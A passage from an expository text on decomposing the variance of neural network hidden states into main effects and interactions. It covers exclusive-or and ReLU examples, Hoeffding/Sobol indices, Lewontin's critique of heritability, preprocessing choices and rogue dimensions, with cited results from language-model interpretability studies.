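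The two readings are compatible but matter for different purposes. An additive model can summarize a layer, but someone who adds a single vector to turn nouns into verbs should expect to miss most of the typical difference. It therefore helps to compare an interaction with the smaller main effect as well as with the total.

Interactions can also be large. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, small six-layer transformers had to infer which of three hidden rules had generated a sequence. When each rule was a loaded die, the next token didn't depend on the current one, and the interaction between rule and current token never exceeded 1.3% of the variance between cells. When each rule was a table of next-token probabilities for each current token, the right prediction depended on the combination of rule and current token, and the interaction rose from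 under 0.1% in the first layer to 12.5% in the fourth and 51.2% in the last. Noise can't explain this, since rule and token together left only 0.5% of the last layer's variance unexplained.

A language model's outputs can also show large interactions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether a model's probability of answering correctly is a sum of how well it knows the fact and how hard the question type is. The interaction between fact and question type accounted for 41% of the variance in the final model.

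The month prompts that Arora and colleagues used are an extreme case. With months A, B and C in the three slots, the answer is C + B − A, counting around the year. Fixing any one or two months leaves all twelve answers equally likely. Anything in the hidden state that depends only on the answer therefore averages out of every main effect and pairwise interaction, and ends up in the three-way interaction.

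In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of this three-way interaction rose sharply around layers 17 and 18 of 32, and it became organized by the answer at the same depth. Subtracting it from the last token's activations after that point sharply reduced accuracy. When Arora and colleagues instead kept only the mean and the three-way interaction, the correct month was among the model's top three guesses more often than without any intervention. An additive model of those layers would omit the three-way interaction, which is the only component that contains the answer.

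## What does an additive model miss when the code is nonlinear or the factors are wrong?

Exclusive-or is a much smaller counterpart to the month prompts. In it, a unit's activation depends only on whether two factors agree. Let the factors $a$ and $b$ each be −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the activation be the product $ab$, which is 1 when the factors agree and −1 when they differ.

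The average activation is 0 for both $a = -1$ and $a = +1$, so $a$ has no main effect, and neither does $b$. The interaction accounts for 100% of the variance. Regressions on $a$, on $b$, and on both without an interaction explain none of it, even though the two factors together fully determine the activation. A factor can therefore have a share of zero in an additive model even when the activation depends on it.

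Now take a unit that adds the two factors and applies the ReLU function. Its activation is 2 when both factors are +1 and 0 otherwise, which we can write as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 ab$$

The last three terms each have a variance of 1/4, so the two main effects and the interaction each account for one third of the variance. The input to the unit was a plain sum, so the interaction comes entirely from the threshold. If we add a constant of 1 to the input and keep the weights on $a$ and $b$ the same, the interaction's share falls to 5%. With a constant of 2, the input is never negative and the interaction disappears.

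A large interaction is therefore weak evidence that a network has a special mechanism for the combination. Thresholds like this one also explain how Houghton and colleagues' ReLU learners could form small interactions that the artificial languages didn't contain.

A layer with a modest interaction share can also contain a pure exclusive-or. Suppose a layer has two units, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b). The interaction accounts for a third of the layer's variance. A unit in the next layer that adds the two activations gets $1 + ab$, which is exclusive-or plus a constant. A unit that subtracts the second from the first gets $a + b$, which has no interaction. We can't tell from the one-third share which of these the network computes.

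### Interactions that depend on the scale

If a unit computes $\exp(a+b)$, the interaction accounts for 22% of its variance. Taking the logarithm of the activation leaves $a + b$, which has no interaction. Whether the factors interact here depends on the scale used to measure the activation.

| Unit computes | Both −1 | One of each | Both +1 | Each main effect | Interaction | Can rescaling remove it? |
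|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp(a+b)$ | 0.14 | 1 | 7.39 | 39% | 22% | Yes |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 33% | 33% | No |
| $ab$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0% | 100% | No |

"Rescaling" means applying a strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, to the activation, which preserves the order of the values. In the last row, raising $a$ raises the activation when $b$ is +1 and lowers it when $b$ is −1. Statisticians call this a crossover. Rescaling can't remove it, because in an additive table the effect of $a$ has the same direction at every level of $b$. The ReLU unit has no crossover, but raising $a$ does nothing when $b$ is −1. Rescaling can't separate two equal activations, so this interaction stays too.

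For a single unit and two factors with two levels each, some rescaling of the activation removes the interaction if each factor moves the activation in the same direction at both levels of the other. Designs with more factors or levels must meet further conditions.

The next layer multiplies hidden activations, not their logarithms, by its weights, which is a good reason to leave the activations untransformed. The choice of scale is less obvious for a model's outputs. Suppose the log odds that a model assigns to some token are $a + b - 2$. The factors don't interact on that scale, but the corresponding probabilities are 2%, 12% and 50%, and the interaction accounts for 14% of their variance. A crossover is safer evidence that one factor changes the effect of the other, because it appears on both scales. It still doesn't identify the mechanism, since two thresholded sums were enough to produce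 one above.

### Curves within one factor

An additive model with one-hot levels can fail only because of how factors combine, but a model that is linear in a numeric factor can also fail because the network represents that factor nonlinearly. Suppose two units place the twelve months evenly around a circle. A regression on the month number, from 1 to 12, explains only 31% of the variance, whichever month we start counting from. One-hot month labels explain all of it, as do two columns with the sine and cosine of the month's angle.

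A linear predictor can also miss a factor completely. If a unit is active only at the middle of five positions, a linear fit to position number explains 0% of its variance, while one-hot coding of position explains 100%. Song and Zhong could see the spiral of position vectors in GPT-2 because they averaged the hidden states at each position separately, which is equivalent to one-hot coding.

One-hot coding needs a separate vector for each level and can't make predictions for levels that are missing from the data. Two inputs rarely have exactly the same value of a continuous factor, so researchers have to divide its range into bins or choose a set of smooth functions.

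If factors are correlated, a missed curve can pass for an interaction. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normal with a correlation of $r$, and let a unit compute $x_1^2$. Neither factor explains any variance linearly. But if we add the product $x_1x_2$ to the regression as an interaction term, it explains

$$\frac{2r^2}{1+r^2}$$

of the variance, or 53% for $r = 0.6$, although the unit doesn't use $x_2$. Adding $x_1^2$ to the regression as well would reduce the product's contribution to zero.

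A curved code can also turn a sum of factors into a genuine interaction. Suppose two factors each rotate a point on a circle, clockwise at one level and counterclockwise at the other, and their angles add. If each factor rotates the point by 15°, the interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance. At 45° it accounts for a third, and at 90° for all of it. Two quarter turns in the same direction, whether clockwise or counterclockwise, end at the opposite side of the circle, while turns in different directions cancel, so the code is exclusive-or. The month prompts are the twelve-level version, since the model adds and subtracts months around the year.

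### The general decomposition

The mathematician Wassily Hoeffding showed how to split any function of independent inputs into main effects and interactions, provided its variance is finite. This is functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x_1,\dots,x_d)$$

Here $f_0$ is the mean of $f$. We get $f_i$ by averaging $f$ over all inputs except $x_i$ and subtracting $f_0$. We get $f_{ij}$ by averaging $f$ over all inputs except $x_i$ and $x_j$ and subtracting $f_0$, $f_i$ and $f_j$. For factors with a few levels, this gives the vectors of ordinary analysis of variance. For a continuous factor, $f_i$ is a curve.

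The equation alone doesn't determine the terms. Märtens and Yau (2020) point out in *Neural Decomposition* that a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can ignore $x_2$, so the interaction term could absorb the main effect of $x_1$. To prevent this, we require every term to average to zero over each of its own inputs. The terms are then orthogonal, so their variances add up to the total. The interactions in the *walk* and *run* table met this requirement because they summed to zero along every row and column.

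Dividing each term's variance by the total gives its Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

where $u$ is the set of inputs in the term. The indices add up to 1. A factor's total index is the sum of the indices of all terms that involve it. In the exclusive-or example, each factor has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

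A standard test function, the Ishigami function, combines a curve with an interaction:

$$f(x) = \sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3^4 \sin x_1$$

Let each input be uniform between −π and π. Then $x_1$ has an index of 31%, $x_2$ has 44%, the interaction of $x_1$ with $x_3$ has 24%, and all other terms have 0%. A linear regression on the three inputs explains only 19% of the variance. It misses the effect of $x_2$ entirely because $\sin^2 x_2$ is symmetric around zero. An additive model that fits a curve of any shape to each input explains 76%. The remaining 24% comes from the interaction, which is the only way $x_3$ affects the result.

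We can compare the same three models for a hidden layer. When the factors are independent and there is enough data, the gap between the linear and one-hot additive models measures the nonlinear effects of individual factors, and the gap between the one-hot additive and saturated models measures interactions between factors.

A saturated model quickly becomes impractical as factors are added. With $d$ factors it has $2^d$ terms including the mean, so 10 factors give 1,024 terms and 20 give more than a million. The number of cells can grow even faster. Five factors with ten levels each have 100,000 cells, while their main effects require only 45 free vectors and their pairwise interactions another 810. Researchers therefore often stop at pairwise interactions. With many inputs, even these can be too numerous to estimate, so *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables*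 (2013) assumes that most terms are zero.

Some researchers have built the decomposition into neural networks. Märtens and Yau trained a generative model whose output is a sum of small networks, one for each term, and penalized nonzero averages. Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, fitted a network's mixed partial derivative to the function of interest. They can then calculate an integral over five inputs with 32 evaluations of the network, whereas numerical approximation can take 10,000 or more. Their estimates for the Ishigami function were within about one percentage point of the true indices. Both methods decompose a function that a network has learned to fit, not the hidden states of an existing network.

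### When the factors depend on each other

Hoeffding's formulas rely on independent inputs. If *walk* is usually a verb, the average for *walk* over all other factors still includes part of the effect of being a verb. That is why word and class could each explain 80% of the variance in the ten-input example.

Giles Hooker proposed a generalization in 2007, which Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, extended. It requires two terms to be uncorrelated only if one of them contains all the inputs of the other. The interaction between word and class must be uncorrelated with the word effect and with the class effect, but these two effects may correlate with each other. Chastaing and colleagues then define the index of a term as

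$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u) + \sum_v \mathrm{Cov}(f_u, f_v)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

where $v$ runs over the terms that may correlate with $u$. These indices add up to 1 again. In the ten-input example, word and class each get (1 + 0.6)/3.2 = 50%.

For additive effects like these, the index equals the product measure, so it has the same weaknesses. For example, if a unit computes class − 0.3 × word and the two factors have a correlation of 0.6, word gets an index of −12% even though the unit uses word.

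The decomposition also requires every combination of factor values to occur often enough. Chastaing and colleagues assume that each combination's probability is at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the factors were independent. This assumption fails if even one combination never occurs. With two words and two classes, for example, an additive model fits any three of the four combinations exactly, so the data can't reveal an interaction if the fourth is missing.

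*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proved that a unique decomposition exists under weaker conditions. One of those conditions still rules out inputs that determine each other exactly, as word and part of speech do in a data set where *walk* appears only as a verb and *play* only as a noun.

### Tasks and tokens as factors

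In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small transformers to infer a hidden rule, or task, from each sequence. Besides the loaded dice and the next-token tables (Markov chains), they used linear regression, where the model sees inputs of six numbers each, paired with their outputs, and has to predict the next output.

With three tasks and a long context, task and current token together left at most 2.5% of the variance unexplained in any layer for dice, 7.1% for Markov chains and 8.4% for regression. Because the regression inputs are continuous, Yan and colleagues tested additivity for regression by comparing one slope shared by all tasks with a separate slope for each. The separate slopes accounted for at most 11.7% of the explained variance, in a late layer.

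That test is linear in the input, so it would miss a curved code, and there are signs of one. In related regression models, the squared length of the input explained up to 77% of the variance along two directions that matter for predictions on unfamiliar tasks, with the peak in the third of 16 layers. A linear function of the input's six numbers can't reproduce its squared length.

Yan and colleagues examined the large interaction in the last layers of the Markov model by adding the model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) to an additive regression on task and token. In the last layer, the logits accounted for 86% of what task and token left unexplained. They conclude that the additive model fails there because the hidden state encodes the next-token prediction, not because task and token genuinely interact.

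The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second doesn't follow, because the correct prediction in a Markov chain depends on the combination of task and token. Using the logits as predictors therefore brings that interaction into the regression. The test is also partly circular in the last layer, since the model computes its logits from that layer's hidden state.

Early in a sequence, the task label is not quite the right factor, because the tokens don't yet identify the task. Yan and colleagues found that the hidden state is then close to a weighted average of the three task vectors (the main effects of the tasks) plus a token vector. The weights closely follow the probability of each task given the tokens so far. This description fits most layers well, but it explains only 60% and 52% of the variance in the last two layers of the Markov model.

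The model also uses these weights. Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace of the task vectors with a random mixture of the three vectors, then compared the model's predictions with those implied by that mixture of tasks. The replacement reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the Markov model, the divergence was 0.14 when two of the task vectors were swapped and 0.22 with random vectors of the same length, so the individual vectors matter, not just the subspace they span.

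### Unfamiliar tasks

Labels for three tasks can't describe how a model handles other tasks. Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare ones. Models trained with few rare tasks treated a new task as a mixture of familiar ones. Models trained with many relied instead on statistics of the current sequence, such as how often one token followed another, and their hidden states for new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the subspace of the three common tasks.

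Yan and colleagues tested two subspaces by intervention. One was the subspace of the three common tasks. To find the other, they searched for the directions whose suppression most damaged predictions on rare tasks. The table gives the damage in the middle layers as a percentage of the benefit that the model normally gets from context, so at 100% the context no longer helps:

| | Common-task subspace: damage to common tasks | Common-task subspace: damage to new tasks | Second subspace: damage to common tasks | Second subspace: damage to new tasks |
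|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions instead of the second subspace reduced performance on new tasks by only 2% to 3%. Repeating the experiment for dice and Markov chains with three new random seeds gave the same pattern.

The intervention subtracts 1.5 to 2.5 times the component in the subspace, which reverses the component instead of just removing it and may be why the damage can exceed 100%. Yan and colleagues also restricted the search for the second subspace to directions orthogonal to the common tasks' vectors, so low damage to those tasks was already more likely. The separation between the two subspaces is well supported, but the damage percentages don't measure how much of the computation each one contains.

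The second subspace also shows how a reasonable list of factors can be incomplete. The current token, its position and the frequencies of the tokens that had followed it explained 79% to 85% of the variance along these directions in the last two layers of the Markov model, but only 1% to 4% in the first three. Yet suppressing the directions in either of the first two layers eliminated the benefit of context for new tasks. The early layers must encode something else along these directions, or encode the same statistics nonlinearly.

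Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models examples of tasks such as translating English words into French. In the best layer of each model, the vectors for 12 such tasks accounted for 51% to 70% of the variance on new prompts. On unnatural tasks, such as spelling the answer backwards, the vectors accounted for at most 12%, except in Gemma-3-4B, where they accounted for 38% even on ordinary prose. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether task and token effects are additive, which would require estimates for many real tokens.

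### Too short a window and the wrong summary

The current token is the right second factor only if the next token depends on nothing earlier in the sequence except through the task. Yan and colleagues also trained models on chains in which the next token depends on the last two to ten tokens. These are results for the fourth of six layers:

| Next token depends on | Unexplained by task and current token | Unexplained by task and all the tokens that matter |
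|---|---|---|
| Last 2 of 8 possible symbols | 66% | 13% |
| Last 3 of 8 | 79% | 6% |
| Last 5 of 8 | 77% | 2% |
| Last 10 of 2 | 90% | 8% |

The first row is the most trustworthy. Two tokens with eight possible values each form only 64 windows, but five tokens form 32,768. Yan and colleagues used 1,024 sequences per task in their main experiments. With so few sequences, most of the longer windows that appear would appear only once, and a cell with one observation has no scatter. Part of the drop from 77% to 2% could therefore come from the larger number of cells.

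A factor can also cover the whole context and still be the wrong summary of it. In the last experiment, Yan and colleagues hid a balanced string of 20 brackets, like (()()) but longer, among random symbols. An obvious guess is that the model tracks the running count of unmatched opening brackets. If all 16,796 balanced strings of this length are equally likely, this count and the number of brackets so far together determine the probability that the next bracket is an opening one.

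The count explained at most 42% of the variance in any layer:

| Layer | Unexplained by the count | Unexplained by the full sequence of brackets so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2% |
| 2 | 81% | 3% |
| 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 4 | 58% | 3% |
| 5 | 66% | 3% |
| 6 | 63% | 4% |

The number of cells can't explain the difference here. Yan and colleagues used 64 bracket strings with 256 sequences each, so even if every string were its own cell, each cell would have plenty of observations.

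The 58% to 84% is variance between hidden states that have the same count, so no function of the count, linear or not, could explain it. A classifier recovered the exact sequence of the first seven brackets from a two-dimensional projection of the last layer with 98.6% accuracy. There are 35 such sequences but only four possible counts. This information would be useful to a model that has memorized particular strings, because the earlier brackets help identify the string and therefore what comes next.

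## Would the shares be the same with other inputs or other preprocessing?

Suppose we replace *play* in the first invented layer with *stroll*, which the network represents much more like *walk*. The activations for *stroll* are (5, 3) as a noun and (5, 1) as a verb. The average activations of *walk* and *stroll* are 2 apart, while those of *walk* and *play* were 6 apart. Word's share of the variance therefore falls from 90% to 50%, and part of speech's share rises from 10% to 50%, even though the network's weights and the effect of part of speech are the same as before.

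A factor's share of variance depends on both the network and the inputs. The variance a factor contributes grows with the square of the range over which it varies. If a unit computes $a + b$ and the two factors are independent with equal variance, each accounts for half of the unit's variance. If we triple the range of $a$, it accounts for 90%.

Something similar happens with real text. Song and Zhong found that the relative norm of position in Llama 2 was 0.14 on web text, 0.07 on Wikipedia and 0.21 on computer code from GitHub.

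### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists argued about this problem long before anyone partitioned the variance of hidden states. Some writers took a high heritability, the share of a trait's variance that genetic differences account for, to mean that changing the environment would have little effect. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) replied that a trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment.

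If two people lay bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't measure their contributions. Analysis of variance avoids this difficulty by measuring how much of the deviation from the average goes with each factor. Lewontin objected that the result is local, because it depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be in the sample.

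Here is an example with a single unit:

$$h = a + b + ab$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent with a variance of 1, and let $a$ have a mean of 0. If $b$ has mean $m$, we can write it as $m + b'$, where $b'$ has a mean of 0. Then

$$h = m + (1+m)\,a + b' + ab'$$

The last three terms are the main effect of $a$, the main effect of $b$ and the interaction. Their variances are $(1+m)^2$, 1 and 1, so the shares depend on $m$:

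| Mean of $b$ | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 16/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |

Raising $a$ by 1 raises $h$ by $1 + b$. The main effect of $a$ averages this over $b$, so it depends on which values of $b$ the inputs contain. When $b$ has a mean of −1, the increases and decreases cancel and $a$ seems to do nothing. When $b$ has a mean of 3, the interaction accounts for only 6% of the variance, and a researcher could conclude that the unit just adds its inputs. Lewontin makes this point against people who cite a small interaction to justify an additive model. The interaction will usually look much smaller in a sample with a narrow range of environments than it is over the whole range.

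Holding a factor constant can also change the total variance by an amount different from that factor's share. When $b$ has a mean of 0, the total variance is 3. Fixing $b$ at 1 gives $h = 1 + 2a$ and raises the variance to 4, while fixing $b$ at −1 lowers it to 0.

Lewontin makes an exception for factors that don't interact. Each factor then has the same effect at every level of the other, so the estimated effects hold in other populations too. The shares still don't carry over, as in the *stroll* example, where the layer is perfectly additive.

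### Replies to Lewontin

Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, accepts that heritability is local but argues that it can still be evidence about causes. Whether an estimate holds elsewhere is an empirical question, and researchers have found high heritability for general intelligence in countries with quite different conditions. Even if an estimate doesn't generalize, the relationship may be causal in the population studied. Egeland also thinks Lewontin sets the standard for causal claims too high, since we know that sugar consumption causes diabetes without having studied every possible environment, and that a third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ without knowing the full mechanism.

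These replies are convincing within limits, but Egeland's argument assumes that genes and environment don't interact or correlate strongly. It also supports inference in only one direction. If we vary $a$ independently of everything else and find a nonzero main effect, then $a$ affects $h$ for at least some values of $b$. But $a$ can also affect $h$ and have a main effect of zero, as in exclusive-or and the first row of the table.

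Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a different complaint, that Lewontin's examples conflate statistical effects with measurable factors. A genotype effect is an average difference in a trait, and finding the genes responsible is a further step.

Additive genetic effects often account for more trait variance than interactions do, but how much more depends on the conditions. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation in yeast* reports that additive effects account for 43% of trait variance on average, and interactions between pairs of genes for 9%. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, the additive share for yeast growth ranges from 38% in a rich medium to 76% in the presence of cadmium chloride, while all genetic effects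 together account for 95% to 99%.

A large additive share doesn't show that genes act additively either. Huang and Mackay found that models with arbitrary codings of gene effects, including ones that look non-additive, can also capture most of the genetic variance (*The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, 2016). The last row of the table above is a simple example, in which a non-additive formula produces a large main effect.

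Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction instead, which is a table of the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. Researchers can't fill in this table for complex human traits, because they can't raise the same genotype in many environments. For a network, the equivalent is the table of cell means, which researchers can fill in by running the inputs. If they publish the cell means and the variance within each cell, readers can calculate the shares for any other mixture of the same cells, but not for words or classes that nobody tested.

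### Counting tokens or types

In ordinary text, which is one such mixture, some words are far more common than others. In the *walk* and *run* layer, the shares of word, class and interaction were 63%, 33% and 4% with every cell counted equally. If nine in ten inputs contained *run*, and each word were still a noun half the time, the factors would remain uncorrelated, but word would account for 29%, class for 69% and the interaction for 2%.

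The ranking reverses partly because most inputs now share a word, which reduces the variation between words. The average class effect also moves toward the effect for *run*, which is larger than the one for *walk*. Equal weights are appropriate for studying how the network represents a set of words, and frequency weights for studying its typical states on text. Abrahao's nested split uses frequency weights, so the most common tokens influence its results most.

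### One layer, six answers

Researchers usually transform activations before analyzing them, and this can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Here is the original *walk* and *play* layer after several common steps:

| Preprocessing | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean (the usual definition) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Don't subtract the mean | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| Also divide each unit by its standard deviation | 50% | 50% | 0% |
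| Divide each input's vector by its length, then subtract the mean | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| Keep only the first principal component | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the first principal component | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, the mean vector accounts for the remaining 67% of the squared length. Variance is computed after subtracting the mean, so centering mainly matters for methods that don't already subtract it, such as cosine similarity.

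The third row shows what happens when every unit gets equal weight. If unit $k$ has variance $v_k$ and a factor explains a share $R_k^2$ of it, the factor's share for the whole layer is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_k v_k R_k^2}{\sum_k v_k}$$

Dividing each unit by its standard deviation makes all the $v_k$ equal, so the result is the plain average of the $R_k^2$. Without this step, units that vary more get more weight.

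### Rogue dimensions

In language models, a few units can vary so much that they dominate the total variance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called these rogue dimensions and studied them in four models with 768 units per layer: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In one test, they calculated the Euclidean distances between pairs of tokens, removed the units with the highest variance and calculated the distances again. In layer 9 of GPT-2, the new distances explained 99% of the variance in the old ones after removing one unit, but only 0.2% after removing three. BERT was much less sensitive, and up to layer 8 its distances without the top three units still explained about 97% or more.

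The average squared distance between two representations is twice the total variance, so a share of variance in a layer like GPT-2's ninth may mostly reflect three of its 768 units.

Many of these extreme values occur at particular tokens, especially periods and the first token of the input. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined has a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position and nearly constant across inputs. Suppose a layer has 768 units, each with a variance of 1, and one of them is 1,000 higher at the first token of each 512-token input. Whether a token comes first then accounts for 72% of the total variance. If we drop the first tokens, as Song and Zhong did, this factor disappears and the shares of factors that vary among the other tokens rise about 3.5-fold.

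Standardizing each unit helps. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought similarities between words closer to human judgments in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have high variance as well as a large mean.

But standardization also depends on the inputs. In the example with 512 tokens, the first tokens give the outlier unit a standard deviation of 44, so dividing by it nearly erases the unit's ordinary variation at all the other tokens. Standardization also gives a unit that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot. Reporting both versions is best, because a large difference between them shows that a few units are responsible for the result.

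### Layer normalization and principal components

Transformers normalize hidden states before using them. Standard layer normalization subtracts each vector's mean over units and divides by its standard deviation over units. The variant in Llama models divides by the root mean square instead, which is equivalent to the fourth row of the table up to a constant.

Unlike standardization, layer normalization uses a different divisor for each input, so it can create an interaction in a layer that was perfectly additive. The vector for *walk* as a noun is more than five times as long as the one for *play* as a verb, so normalization shrinks the same class difference by different amounts. The next part of the network receives the normalized vectors, which is a good reason to analyze them, but some of the interaction may then come from the normalization. Comparing the shares before and after normalization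 shows how much.

Keeping only the largest principal components, the directions with the most variance, makes strong factors look even stronger, and outliers can make this effect extreme. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 language models and found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, very few components accounted for 90% or even 95% of the variance. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, where the number of components needed fell smoothly with depth. A rule such as "keep 95% of the variance" would therefore keep much of the detail in one model's representations and little more than the outliers in another's. Grammatical features such as tense and number can still be present where a few components hold most of the variance. Linear probes on the full hidden states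 identified them in English with an accuracy of about 90% or more throughout the layers.

Removing the top components has the opposite problem. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing seven generally helped, but the results depended heavily on the number removed. In RoBERTa, removing only the first worked better.

### When the predictors change

An encoding model also requires a choice of features. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, kept the images, brain recordings and visual features the same and changed only the text describing the images. The recordings came from two people who each saw 10,000 photographs three times in an fMRI scanner. DINOv2, an image model, supplied the visual features, and MPNet, a text model, turned the descriptions into vectors.

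Nadolskis and colleagues fitted banded ridge regressions on the text alone and on text and vision together. They then measured how much vision added to the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, after adjusting for noise in the recordings. These are the results for scene-selective regions in the first person, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Description | Average number of words | Text alone | Text and vision | Added by vision |
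|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caption | 10.4 | 0.546 | 0.642 | 0.095 |
| Spoken narrative | 41.3 | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
| Four captions | 41.7 | 0.606 | 0.659 | 0.053 |
| Opening words of the narrative | 10.4 | 0.409 | 0.625 | 0.216 |

Vision adds less to captions than to narratives of the same length, which might suggest that captions contain more of the visual information that these regions represent. The difference (captions minus narratives) is −0.031 in one participant and −0.023 in the other when four captions are used to match the length of a narrative. It is −0.121 and −0.116 when the narratives are shortened to the length of one caption. The result reverses if one caption is compared with a full narrative, which is four times as long. Vision then adds more to the caption, by 0.012 and 0.015.

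The other regions shifted in the same direction, by 0.030 to 0.050, though most comparisons there were already negative. Most of each difference came from how well the text alone predicted brain activity. In the original comparison, the predictions from text and vision together were almost identical for captions and narratives.

Length may not be the only cause, because four captions also come from four people and repeat some information. Even two excerpts of the same length from the same narrative gave results that differed by about 0.02. In another control, Nadolskis and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers with random ones from other descriptions. Captions kept their advantage in regions that respond to faces and bodies, so it can't be attributed specifically to the original words. In scene-selective regions, the advantage reversed again.

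They recommend three safeguards:

- Match the feature sets on obvious differences such as length.
- Report the accuracy of each model as well as the difference between them.
- Repeat the analysis with features built in another way, or with the relevant content scrambled.

The same advice applies to unique variance in a network's activations, such as the variance that syntax explains beyond a fastText word vector in the regressions of Shen and colleagues.

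### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons between layers are the safest. If the inputs, labels and preprocessing are the same, a difference in shares must come from the network. Houghton and colleagues used the same words in the same sentences at every layer, so changes in the inputs can't explain why the interaction grows with depth. Shares don't depend on the overall scale of the activations. This matters in GPT-2, where Song and Zhong found that the average length of the hidden states grows more than 100-fold across the layers. Outliers can still affect the comparison, since they can appear in some layers and not others.

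Comparing models on the same inputs is also reasonable, but it requires more precautions. Different models split words differently, so researchers need a common rule for choosing the position, such as Li and Subramani's use of the last piece of each word. Outliers also vary a lot between models, so researchers should check that the difference remains after standardization. Even equivalent networks, such as the four-unit ones of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, can differ in geometry, and a small set of test inputs can hide or exaggerate this difference.

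A difference between models on one set of inputs may not hold on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik and colleagues, 2024) measured the similarity between every pair of 64 image models on each of 23 datasets, and checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on the others. Relative similarity carried over most reliably for models that had learned from images without labels, and less reliably for image classifiers and models trained on images with text. Architecture and size seemed to matter little. The study measured similarities between models, not shares of variance, but both depend on the inputs in the same way.

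Comparing shares from studies that used different words, ranges or weights makes little sense. A share in the training data isn't comparable with a share in the network either. Houghton and colleagues note that a learner trained on a language that is 85% interaction can form a representation with a much smaller interaction share, because the 85% describes the scores of possible next tokens and the smaller share describes a hidden layer.

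A ranking of two factors in the same layer holds only for the inputs tested. Word mattered more than part of speech when the inputs used *walk* and *play*, but not when they used *walk* and *stroll*. The size of a specific change is easier to interpret. In both versions of that layer, changing noun to verb moves the representation by 2, while changing *walk* to *play* moves it by 6 and changing *walk* to *stroll* moves it by 2.

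## Does a large share of variance mean that the network uses the factor?

In the layer for *walk* and *play*, changing the word moves unit 1 by 6 and changing the part of speech moves unit 2 by 2, so the word accounts for 90% of the variance and the part of speech for 10%. Suppose the next layer has one unit with a weight of 1 on unit 1 and another with a weight of 3 on unit 2. Changing the word then moves the first of these units by 6, and changing the part of speech also moves the second by 6. If the weight on unit 1 were 0, the word would have no effect on the next layer but would still account for 90% of the variance in this one.

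Let $d$ be the difference between the average representations at the two levels of a balanced factor, and let $w$ be the weights of a unit in the next layer. The factor contributes a variance of $\lVert d \rVert^2/4$, but it changes the unit's input by $w \cdot d$. The share of variance depends on the length of $d$ but not on $w$.

Researchers often treat variance as a measure of importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a linking assumption, because it links what we can measure to what we want to know. The paper argues that principal component analysis, regression and representational similarity analysis all depend on it.

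### Equal use, unequal shares

The networks that output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd) get both right every time. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

A tenfold difference in variance means that the easy feature's difference vector is about 3.2 (√10) times as long as the hard feature's. The output weights can compensate by being more sensitive to the hard feature's direction.

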